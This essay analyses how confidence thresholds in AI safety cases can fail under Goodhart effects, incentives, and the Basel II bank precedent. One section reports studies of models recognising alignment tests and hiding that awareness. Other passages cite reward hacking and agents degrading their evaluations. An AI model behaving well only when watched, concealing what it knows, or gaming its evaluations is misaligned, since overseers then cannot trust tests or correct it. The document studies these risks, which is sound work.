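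Simply rerunning the panel and choosing the most favourable result can change a probability considerably. The panel gave an average probability of 67% to the defeater that developers have little incentive to shut a system down, with a standard deviation of six points between runs. If the results follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten runs will be about 58% on average. The effect compounds when a claim depends on several leaves. Suppose a claim needs seven independent leaves, and the panel's average for each is 95%, with a standard deviation of two points. Reporting the best of ten runs raises each leaf to about 98%, and the product of the seven rises from 70% to 87%.

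A regulator who reruns the panel can catch this, because new runs will average 95% again. Selecting among prompts is harder to catch. If the drafter tries 20 prompts and keeps one that reliably produces 98%, the regulator will also get about 98%, even though the figure is biased.

Forecasting provides a measured example of something similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a prompt tuned to bring a model's forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus community. The tuned prompt did better than the original by that measure, but in a live tournament it scored 2.76 points per question, while the original scored 4.71. This looks like Goodhart's law, although the synthesis lists other possible explanations.

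The same synthesis shows that adjusting forecasts after they are made can change which forecaster scores better. One published system had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Statistical recalibration improved the system's score to 0.0934, but nobody had applied the same adjustment to the crowd's forecasts.

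Trying many settings can be legitimate. According to the Hindustan Times, developers of forecasting systems rerun them on past questions with different instructions and learn from the mistakes. This works because the developers know how the events turned out. The drafter of a safety case usually has no outcomes to check against, and may learn only which settings give a higher number.

### Tests that a model can recognise

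Safety cases for AI often rely on tests of how a model behaves. An unsafe model that detects the tests and behaves well only during them will pass about as often as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

Suppose the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the earlier claim that a model won't sabotage its users' work. A safe model always passes the tests, and an unsafe model passes 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

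| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 | 88% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1 | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This percentage doesn't belong in the first column of the table, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. It would also help to know how often the model has the same thought in real use, since a model that always suspects a test cannot tell tests from real work.

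Other results suggest that models can often tell when they are being tested. In evaluations of earlier models, AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish AISI's test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, separated test prompts from deployment prompts using only the internal activity of an older model, Llama 3.3. Models don't always mention that they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

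Much less is known about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but giving little estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

The effect can also make a model look worse in tests than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that showed high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will evaluate them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores are useful for comparing models.

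The assessor has to enter a probability for a leaf, so a ranking is not enough. As long as nobody knows how often an unsafe model would recognise the tests and behave well, an assessor could defend almost any value between 80% and 98% in the example, and a drafter who needs 95% will argue for the top of that range.

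## Four ways a confidence threshold can fail

A regulator has to decide even when the leaf values are uncertain, and one simple rule is "deploy if confidence is at least 99%". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) analyses a rule of the same form, in which a regulator cannot observe the goal and so permits every option that scores at or above a threshold on some proxy. The paper describes four ways the relationship between proxy and goal can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

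The categories overlap, and the forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. But the distinction is useful to a regulator because each variant calls for a different remedy.

No published work seems to apply the four variants to confidence figures, so the applications below are inferences, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named. The closest precedent is a warning from NCC Group, a consultancy, that under goal-based regulation "safe enough" can come to mean only what is easiest to measure.

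### Regressional: luck helps cases to pass

Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for the proxy's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the simplest of the four variants and the one nobody can avoid.

The "deserved" confidence is the confidence that a careful assessor with no stake in the result would reach from the same evidence. The reported figure is the deserved confidence plus an error. Log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are a convenient scale for this because they have no upper limit, whereas percentages stop at 100%. On this scale 88% is about 2, and 99% is about 4.6.

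Suppose the deserved values of all submitted cases follow a bell curve centred on 2. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same variance, so they are as likely to lower a figure as to raise it. The best estimate of a case's deserved log-odds is then

2 + r × (reported log-odds − 2),

where r is the variance of the deserved values divided by the total variance of the reported ones. Here r is 0.5. A reported 99% lies 2.6 above the centre, so the best estimate lies 1.3 above it, at 3.3, which is about 96%. The doubt is more than three times what the figure suggests, although nobody was biased.

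| Error variance compared with variance of deserved values | What a reported 99% deserves | Reported figure needed to deserve 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Equal | 96.4% | 99.92% |
| Four times | 92.5% | 99.99997% |

If both standard deviations are 1, about two-thirds of the submitted cases warrant a confidence between 73% and 95%. About 3.3% of cases pass the 99% rule. The average case that passes has a reported confidence of 99.4% but warrants 97.3%, and only about one in 11 passing cases warrants at least 99%. The rule also rejects 38% of the cases that warrant at least 99%.

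The remedy is to correct the figure for luck before comparing it with the threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat and advises "just use Bayes". In the equal-variance example, the regulator would ask for a reported figure of 99.92%.

That advice assumes the regulator knows the centre and the variances. The regulator could estimate r by having two teams calculate figures for the same cases without contact with each other. The correlation between their figures equals r if their errors are independent. But if both teams make the same mistake, they will agree, and the regulator will correct too little.

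### Extremal: a rule that works at 75% may not work at 99%

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, one cause is a simplified model that leaves out terms that are small in ordinary cases but large in extreme ones.

For example, the table applies the product-of-doubts rule to two equally strong legs whose failures have a correlation of just 0.05, which the rule treats as zero.

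| Confidence in each leg | Reported figure | Correct figure | Actual doubt ÷ reported doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.00% | 73.75% | 1.05 |
| 70% | 91.00% | 89.95% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 99.00% | 98.55% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.94% | 6 |

When the legs are strong, even a small dependence between them accounts for most of the remaining doubt. The rule is nearly right in moderate cases, so engineers who tried it only on those might reasonably decide that dependence this weak doesn't matter.

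The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind is stronger than they were designed for. In a safety case, the change probably comes when the developers have dealt with the doubts they know about. The remaining doubt is mostly about the case itself, such as a hazard nobody thought of or a test that someone recorded wrongly, and the propagation rule wasn't designed to measure that. For example, Littlewood and Wright's long run of clean tests lowered confidence because it gave reason to doubt the test oracle.

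A high threshold also requires extreme leaf values. To reach 99% under the product rule, the seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined would need 99.86% confidence in each part, which is even harder to check than the 99.3% needed to reach 95%.

Correcting for luck doesn't help here, because the regulator would estimate the correction from ordinary cases. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that a sharp change is harder to anticipate. The regulator therefore needs to test the rule close to the threshold. For instance, it could add a small correlation or a shared assumption to a case that reports 99% and see how far the figure falls.

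### Heavy-tailed errors

Under a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. If the errors in confidence figures are heavy-tailed and the deserved values are not, a very high figure is mainly a sign of a very large error.

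Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about this kind of rule in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average quality of what passes falls back to the average of everything submitted as the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

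Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four possible outcomes as the threshold rises:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | A situation that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades among the selected cases | Bell curves for both |
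| Weak | Its average stays below the maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | It falls towards its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the goal is lowest |

The regressional example is benign because a higher threshold still selects better cases, even though the correlation between reported and deserved confidence is 0.71 across all cases and only 0.33 among those that pass.

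Raising the threshold can do more harm on the way to a weak outcome than the word "weak" suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a bounded goal with errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, the goal improved, then dropped sharply, and ended at the average it would have without selection.

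Confidence figures could plausibly behave like this because some mistakes are very large in log-odds. The five sensor legs that all assumed clean fuel gave a figure of 99.999% when only 98% was justified. Suppose 1% of all cases contain a gross error that puts the figure above 99.9% regardless of how good the system is, and the other 99% are as in the regressional example.

| Threshold | Deserved by the average passing case, without gross errors | Share of passing cases with a gross error | Deserved by the average passing case, with gross errors |
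|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.8% | 4% | 94.6% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 23% | 96.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 97% | 88.8% |

(The averages are calculated in log-odds and converted back to probabilities.) A threshold of 99.9% excludes nearly all the honest cases but still admits those with gross errors, so the regulator approves cases that are hardly better than the average submission.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide to how selective it is safe to be when errors follow a power law. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and with 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. By the same formula, approving only the top 3.3% would require a correlation above 0.999, which no confidence method is likely to achieve. The guide does not hold in every case. In one of their examples, the goal was also heavy-tailed, and selection became harmful only at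 about the top one in four million.

Nobody knows whether the errors in confidence figures have light or heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, which score a language model's answers. They found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. However, their guarantee for light tails requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they add that the errors probably were not.

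Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic outcome they describe. Capping the final confidence figure at, say, 99.5% would not help a regulator with a 99% threshold, because a capped case still passes. The cap has to limit how much doubt any single step can remove. With such a cap, a fourth or fifth leg could add another "nine" to the figure only if somebody had shown what it catches that the others miss.

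### Causal: producing the sign without the cause

Two things can be correlated because a third causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

The depot's regulator might notice that depots with complete hazard logs tend to have safer shut-offs. Careful teams produce both. If 80% of careful teams and 20% of careless ones complete the log, an assessor who is 80% confident that a team is careful should become 94% confident after seeing a complete log.

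The regulator then issues a template with standard entries and makes a complete log a condition of approval. Every team now completes the log, so a complete log is no longer evidence of care, and the assessor should stay at 80%. But everyone still uses a leaf value of 94% for a complete log, which is now too high even though nobody has cheated and no tank has become more dangerous.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate this variant from the first two because the regulator intervenes here, whereas in the first two it only selects. The completeness of hazard logs was informative as long as teams wrote them for their own purposes.

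Something similar may be happening to safety cases as a whole. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but AI tools can now produce a coherent case without anyone understanding it. They also warn of "pathological coherence", where an argument is coherent only because someone left out awkward facts or drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

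The remedy is to test decision-makers' understanding of the case directly. Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors want them to explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if some evidence were weaker, and defend it without AI assistance. Another exercise is to respond to a plausible AI output that contains a logical flaw. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tried them out to see whether they measure understanding.

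### Adversarial: the drafter knows the rule

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals from the regulator breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A regulator could get the same result by giving a hazard analysis extra credit for every defeater that the engineers resolve, because the engineers would soon write trivial defeaters just to resolve them.

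A developer can also exploit errors that already exist. Suppose a company has ten systems and most wants approval for the profitable ones. It makes generous assumptions in the safety cases for those and cautious assumptions in the rest. The ten confidence figures might be right on average, but the systems that pass would tend to be profitable ones with inflated figures. Manheim and Garrabrant have a simple model with this structure, in which the developer's interest is uncorrelated with the regulator's error until the regulator selects which systems to approve.

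The most direct approach is to add as much error to the confidence figure as the case needs to pass. If drafters can raise the log-odds by up to 2 without detection, any case that deserves at least 93% can report 99% and meet a 99% threshold. Under the product of doubts, one extra leg at 90% confidence raises the log-odds by about 2.3.

The weakest systems need the most inflation, so large errors become associated with poor safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of this combination in which the errors are heavy-tailed and the Goodhart effect is strong. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter or less for error distributions with finite variance, and the fall is faster when the tail is somewhat less heavy. A drafter who stops at 99% would not produce that pattern. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome stays benign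 even when the two depend on each other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its measurements probably do not capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. It warns that its results may stop holding once models can do so. The same caution applies to any test of a confidence method on safety cases whose writers had nothing to gain.

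Statistical corrections don't solve this problem. If the regulator asks for 99.92% to allow for luck, the drafter aims for 99.92%. The regulator needs evidence from outside the drafter's control, and critics who gain from finding the gaps. It can also check whether many figures fall just above the threshold and few just below. Such a cluster is a reason to look more closely but not proof of inflation, since honest developers may also stop work once they reach 99%.

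### What a higher threshold does

A regulator worried about inflated figures could raise the threshold, say from 99% to 99.9%. This works if luck is the only problem. In the regressional example, it raises the confidence that the average passing case deserves from 97.3% to 99.0%. But only about one case in 3,800 then passes, and at least 94% of the cases that deserve 99% fail.

When gross errors occasionally occur, raising the threshold makes the approved cases worse, as the earlier table showed. It also moves every decision further into the range where small dependencies dominate and nobody has tested the rule. For the hazard log, if the regulator knew how much credit every team now receives for the template, a higher threshold could cancel it out, but it would not restore the information that the log used to provide.

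If a drafter games the rule, the effect of a higher threshold depends on how hard it is to inflate the confidence figure. If drafters can never add more than 2 in log-odds, a 99.9% threshold admits only cases that warrant at least 99.3%. But if a drafter can meet the higher threshold just by writing another leg at 90%, while an honest developer has to remove nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, raising the threshold favours the developers the regulator should trust least.

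Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation turns harmful, because neither the true goal nor the tail of the error is observable. They are writing about training general-purpose AI, where they argue, but do not prove, that passing this point is the plausible default. A regulator is in a slightly better position, because it can pay independent teams to reassess a sample of cases. If cases with a reported confidence of 99.9% do no better on reassessment than those with 99%, the higher threshold is not adding any safety that the teams can detect.

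### Sharp thresholds and graded decisions

A sharp threshold approves a case at 99.0% and rejects one at 98.9%, although no assessor can reliably tell them apart. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation, "chain of confidence", that avoids the jump by feeding confidence into an estimate of overall risk:

risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong.

Suppose the depot's tank has a 0.1% chance of overflowing in a year if the safety argument is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.20% at 99% confidence, 0.21% at 98.9%, and 0.50% at 96%, the value corrected for luck. The regulator could match the permission to the risk, for example by allowing unattended filling only up to a certain level, or only on days when the neighbouring site is empty.

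Graded decisions remove the large reward for getting from 98.9% to 99.0%, but they spread the incentive to inflate across a wider range of confidence levels. A developer at 90%, who had no hope of reaching a sharp threshold, now gains something from reporting 92%. The formula also creates a new target, since the developer can push for a lower estimate of the risk that would apply if the safety argument were wrong. Reducing that estimate from 10% to 1% lowers the calculated overall risk from 0.20% to 0.11% at the same 99% confidence.

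Existing standards compromise by using several levels of assurance, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite five levels for aircraft software and four for car electronics. Each boundary between levels is still sharp, but less depends on it than on a single decision to approve or reject. A sharp threshold is, however, simple to announce and hard to bargain over, which matters if developers are richer and better staffed than their regulator.

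### An imperfect threshold against unaided judgement

A regulator without a threshold also selects on an imperfect proxy, its own impression of the case. Manheim and Garrabrant note that when errors are random and well behaved, options above the threshold are still better on average than the rest. In the regressional example, the approved cases warrant 97.3% confidence on average, compared with 88% for all submissions.

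Whether judgement would do better depends on the size of its errors. If the regulator approved the same number of cases by judgement, and the variance of its errors was three times the variance of the deserved values, the approved cases would deserve 95.7% confidence on average. If the variance of its errors was a third of the variance of the deserved values, they would deserve 98.1%. Nobody has measured the errors of either method in real safety cases, let alone under pressure from developers.

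A persuasive presentation or a looming deadline can also sway a reviewer, whose judgement may leave little to check afterwards, whereas a calculation leaves a record of every input. However, a drafter can run the calculation privately as often as necessary before submitting anything, while a reviewer's judgement is much harder to anticipate.

The defence is strongest if 99% is a minimum and not a guarantee of approval. Cases below it fail, and reviewers examine the logic of the rest and look for defeaters. Developers then gain much less by inflating the figure, because it only gets them a review, and the threshold still stops weak cases that might otherwise have persuaded the reviewers. This only works if the reviewers are willing to reject cases that report 99%.

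## How a threshold redirects safety work

A confidence threshold affects a safety case long before anyone reviews it, because a team with a deadline has to choose what to work on. Suppose a fuel depot's safety case has a confidence figure of 85% and the regulator requires 90%. A week of engineering, such as fitting a better valve, would add 2 points, while a week of rewriting the argument would add 5. The team would reach the threshold in one week by rewriting, but would need two and a half weeks of engineering.

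This can happen without dishonesty. The first draft may have understated the evidence, in which case a clearer draft deserves a higher confidence figure. The manager sees two respectable tasks and picks the one that opens the depot sooner, but a clearer draft leaves the tank as likely to overflow as before.

In symbols, let f be the points that a week of some activity adds to the figure, and s the improvement in safety from the same week. A team that wants to close the gap quickly chooses the activity with the highest f. The threshold therefore redirects work from engineering to rewriting whenever

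f(rewriting) > f(engineering), although s(rewriting) < s(engineering).

Cheap rewriting eventually runs out. Suppose the first week of it adds 5 points, the second 3 and the third 1, while engineering always adds 2. The quickest plans are then:

| Required figure | Weeks of rewriting | Weeks of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 |
| 97% | 2 | 2 |

A higher threshold can lead to real engineering, but only once the team has used up the easier ways to raise the confidence figure. Anything that makes the safety case easier to rewrite delays that engineering.

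No published study seems to have measured how teams divide their time when they work towards a confidence threshold. The argument here rests on derivations and economic theory, with some support from research on workplace safety. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities meant to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. It argues that these activities are mainly a performance, though they may also prevent injuries. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative work, and that physical safety work was harder for them to do within their organisations. That fits the depot, where a new valve needs a budget and a shutdown, but the safety case can be redrafted without either.

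### Rewarding the task that someone can measure

Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. Paying for results makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention to the tasks that are measured. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality, or neglect the machines they share.

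In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a contractor is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between tasks. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will attend only to punctuality, because it takes no more effort than the other tasks and earns extra money. A fixed wage is therefore best. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while similar clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can monitor quality.

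The result is extreme because the model lets attention move freely between tasks. More generally, rewarding one task becomes less desirable as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. The reward does more good if the tasks help each other. For example, an engineer who runs extra valve trials at the depot might notice the bypass pipe on the way.

Searching for unknown hazards can lower the confidence figure, whereas the contractor's attention to detail merely leaves it unchanged. For example, if the depot's engineers find the bypass pipe, the figure falls.

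A regulator cannot copy the fixed wage, because it has to approve some cases and reject others, but it could ask for the confidence figure without making approval depend on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with weaker incentives for the second. Under that arrangement, people who gain nothing from a high figure could search for hazards at the depot.

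Unlike the contractor's two tasks, rewriting that only moves the figure is not useful. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) calls this kind of effort "window dressing", as opposed to productive effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that when manipulation is possible, the best reward balances the effort wasted on it against the genuine work that the reward encourages. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the multitask model to AI and similarly concludes that it may be better to reward a measurable task less strongly than one could, to protect tasks that nobody can measure.

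### When an evaluation covers only part of the work

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* develops the multitask model for AI agents. It has five axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited effort to spend.
- When an agent has several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

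The model gives each dimension a true value w and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward r. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to what its designer really wants. The agent then acts as if a dimension had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

The paper proves from the first four axioms and this model that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would like, and normally puts in less. Overall quality is lower as a result. Dividing the agent's weight by w gives a "distortion index", which predicts where effort will go and is lowest for uncovered dimensions. When effort is equally productive everywhere, a covered dimension gets too much effort if the evaluation rewards it more than it is worth.

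The theorem implies a loss, but its size depends on λ. Suppose testing for listed hazards and searching for unlisted ones are equally valuable, the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only testing, which it rewards at its true value. With λ at 0.5, the team spends 80% of its time on testing instead of the optimal 50%, and total quality falls by 5%. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99% on testing, and quality falls by 23%.

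A confidence figure distorts safety work when it omits dimensions or weights them wrongly. The paper's further argument, that a single overall score makes things worse because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, would count against any confidence figure. That goes too far, because in the paper's own model the rewards already add up to one total, and a total that included every dimension at its true value would distort nothing.

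The second main result concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 quality dimensions and 100 tools have at least 5,050. Evaluators who can run only five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Safety cases have a similar problem, because any two items of evidence may share a weakness and 110 items form 5,995 pairs.

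The paper proves that coverage shrinks, but its conclusion that distortion must keep growing does not follow. In the square-root example with λ at 0.5, the loss is 5% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions and only 0.5% when it covers 1%, because an evaluation that rewards so little hardly changes behaviour. The conclusion holds in this example if the total reward stays the same and is spread over fewer dimensions. A confidence threshold probably meets this condition, because approval is worth the same to the developer however little the confidence figure covers.

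This all applies to the paper's Goodhart regime, where the evaluation stays fixed. In the Campbell regime, the agent degrades the evaluation. Here the paper assumes that more capable agents produce more complex work, which is harder to evaluate even if the agents don't intend it to be. It conjectures that, beyond some level of capability, an agent would gain more from weakening the evaluation than from doing more useful work, and that additional capability could then leave the designer worse off. The paper does not prove that such a level exists in general, and it describes its extra assumption as plausible but deniable. If the conjectures are right, improving the evaluation may not be enough, because the agent could degrade it faster. A developer might unintentionally do the same to a regulator by submitting a safety case too long and intricate for anyone to check properly.

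### Which doubts to tackle first

Barrett and colleagues propose an order for investigating defeaters, partly based on the confidence figure. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved true. The team scores the rest:

score = (Wₚ × probability + Wᵢ × impact) ÷ (Wₑ × effort).

Probability here is the chance that the defeater proves true, and impact is the rise in confidence in the top claim if the team refutes the defeater. Effort is a subjective estimate between 0 and 1. The team chooses the three weights W in advance.

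Their example comes from the argument for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. One doubt is that novel attacks may go undetected for weeks, as some have in the past, and another is that executives under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the shutdown protocol. The table adds an invented third doubt that is almost certainly false, and sets all weights to 1. The last column shows the expected rise in confidence per unit of effort, calculated as (1 − probability) × impact ÷ effort. It uses 1 − probability because only refuting a doubt raises confidence immediately.

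| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score | Expected rise per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Executives don't shut the system down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Invented weak doubt | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

A team that cared only about the confidence figure would start with the weak doubt, since trying to refute it would almost certainly raise the figure. Barrett and colleagues' formula ranks that doubt last because it gives higher scores to defeaters that are likely to prove true, and in the example probability affects the score far more than impact does. Their procedure is therefore much less exposed to Goodhart's law than a ranking by expected gain would be.

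Changing the weights could undo this. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact values are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and advise teams to test how much the weights matter. A team could reasonably set the weight on impact to 10 to put the two on the same scale. The weak doubt would then score 1.42 and rank above the doubt about executives, at 1.19.

The effort required also discourages work on the doubt about executives, because the suggested remedy, an independent authority over shutdown decisions, would be difficult for a company to accept. The formula does not measure harm, so it does not reflect that detecting attacks within a day would achieve little if executives would keep a dangerous system running.

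Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it, and the impact term depends on the answer. If refutation only restores confidence, looking for defeaters can never raise a team's confidence above where it started, and lowers it whenever the team finds one it cannot refute.

### When to stop

The order in which a team resolves defeaters matters less if it has to resolve all of them, as Assurance 2.0 requires. Claims above an open defeater are unsupported, and Barrett and colleagues call any confidence attached to them meaningless. But they also note that clearing the easy defeaters first can raise the overall figure while the top claim is still unsupported. A team that stops work once the figure reaches a threshold could therefore leave the hard ones unresolved. In their example, whose numbers are only illustrative,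 refuting the doubt about detection raises confidence from 17% to about 25%. If the threshold were 24%, far too low for real use, the team would stop before finding out what the executives would do.

Engineers need some stopping rule because their time is limited and another system may need it more. Bloomfield and Rushby describe setting a threshold that balances cost and confidence, usually informally. Without a fixed number, teams would stop at different points, depending on what another week costs and what it might achieve. With a 95% threshold, a team that would have stopped at 92% keeps going, and a team that would have reached 98% has less reason to continue past 95%. Going from 95% to 97.5% would halve the remaining doubt, but the regulator gives no credit for it. Some teams will still go further out of fear of liability or professional pride, so most figures, but not all, should cluster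 just above the threshold.

Stopping as soon as the figure reaches the threshold also favours figures that are too high by chance. Suppose the evidence justifies 93% confidence, and the team's weekly recalculations vary around that value with a standard deviation of three points. The chance of reaching 95% in any one week is about 25%. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching it at least once in eight weeks is about 90%, even if the team learns nothing.

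Barrett and colleagues came to doubt that the figure would work as a stopping rule, because under the older propagation rules a realistic case might never reach the threshold. The newer rules make a numerical stopping rule more practical and therefore more tempting.

### The case for a visible figure

Putting a figure next to every claim can also help safety work, because a team can see where its argument is weakest and direct its effort there. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example, the 92% for the test oracle stood out as the weak point. Adding the testability check and reviews of the oracle raised that figure to 98%, and the average for the software from 96% to 98%. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly describes risk calculations for power plants as a way to identify, prioritise and reduce the main contributors to risk.

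The propagation rule determines how much work on the weakest claim raises the top figure. The next table shows how much that figure rises when the team adds five percentage points to the strongest or the weakest of the three earlier subclaims, which have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| Rule | Five points on the strongest | Five points on the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Product | 3.4 | 3.8 |
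| Plain average | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Weighted average (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 0 |
| Product of doubts | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Only the product increases most when the weakest claim improves, and the difference is small. The weighted average increases most when the strongest claim improves, which is sensible because that claim covers the largest share of the concern here. With the product of doubts, five points on the strongest leg improve the result twice as much as five on the weakest. In practice, the weakest claim may still be the best one to work on, because gaining five points usually takes less effort when there is more doubt to remove.

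The benefit therefore comes mainly from the confidence figures for individual claims, which a team can use without a threshold. It also depends on the team entering those figures honestly. The 92% for the test oracle was useful because it was low enough to attract attention. When approval depends on the total, a team has a reason to enter 97% instead, which would no longer draw attention to the oracle.

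## What happened when self-calculated risk figures decided approval

Since 2007, large banks in many countries have calculated some of the risk figures that determine how much capital they must hold. Regulators approve the models, but the banks build and run them. This is probably the closest large-scale precedent for developers who calculate their own confidence figures. It is also easier to study, because some borrowers default every year, so researchers can compare the banks' figures with what happened.

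### German banks and their borrowers

A bank's capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Before the international rules known as Basel II, nearly all unsecured company loans in Germany needed the same share of capital, however risky the borrower. Basel II let banks with approved models calculate the capital they needed from their own estimates of the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital requirement, so the bank can lend more.

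Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted such models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. During that period, a bank could be reporting estimates for its loans when only some of those estimates set its capital requirement.

| Average, 2008–2012 | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate set capital |
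|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate (smaller sample) | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, which might explain the gap. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for the same company in the same year, where one bank's estimate set its capital requirement and another's did not. The estimates that set capital requirements were 22–29% lower. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their loans, an increase of 76%.

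The banks underestimated default risk most at the low end of the scale, where a given cut in the estimate lowers the capital requirement most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by their estimates puts the most over-optimistic ones in the lowest group. But if the errors cancelled out overall, the estimates in the highest group would be too high, and those were too low as well. Banks with less capital also reported lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year.

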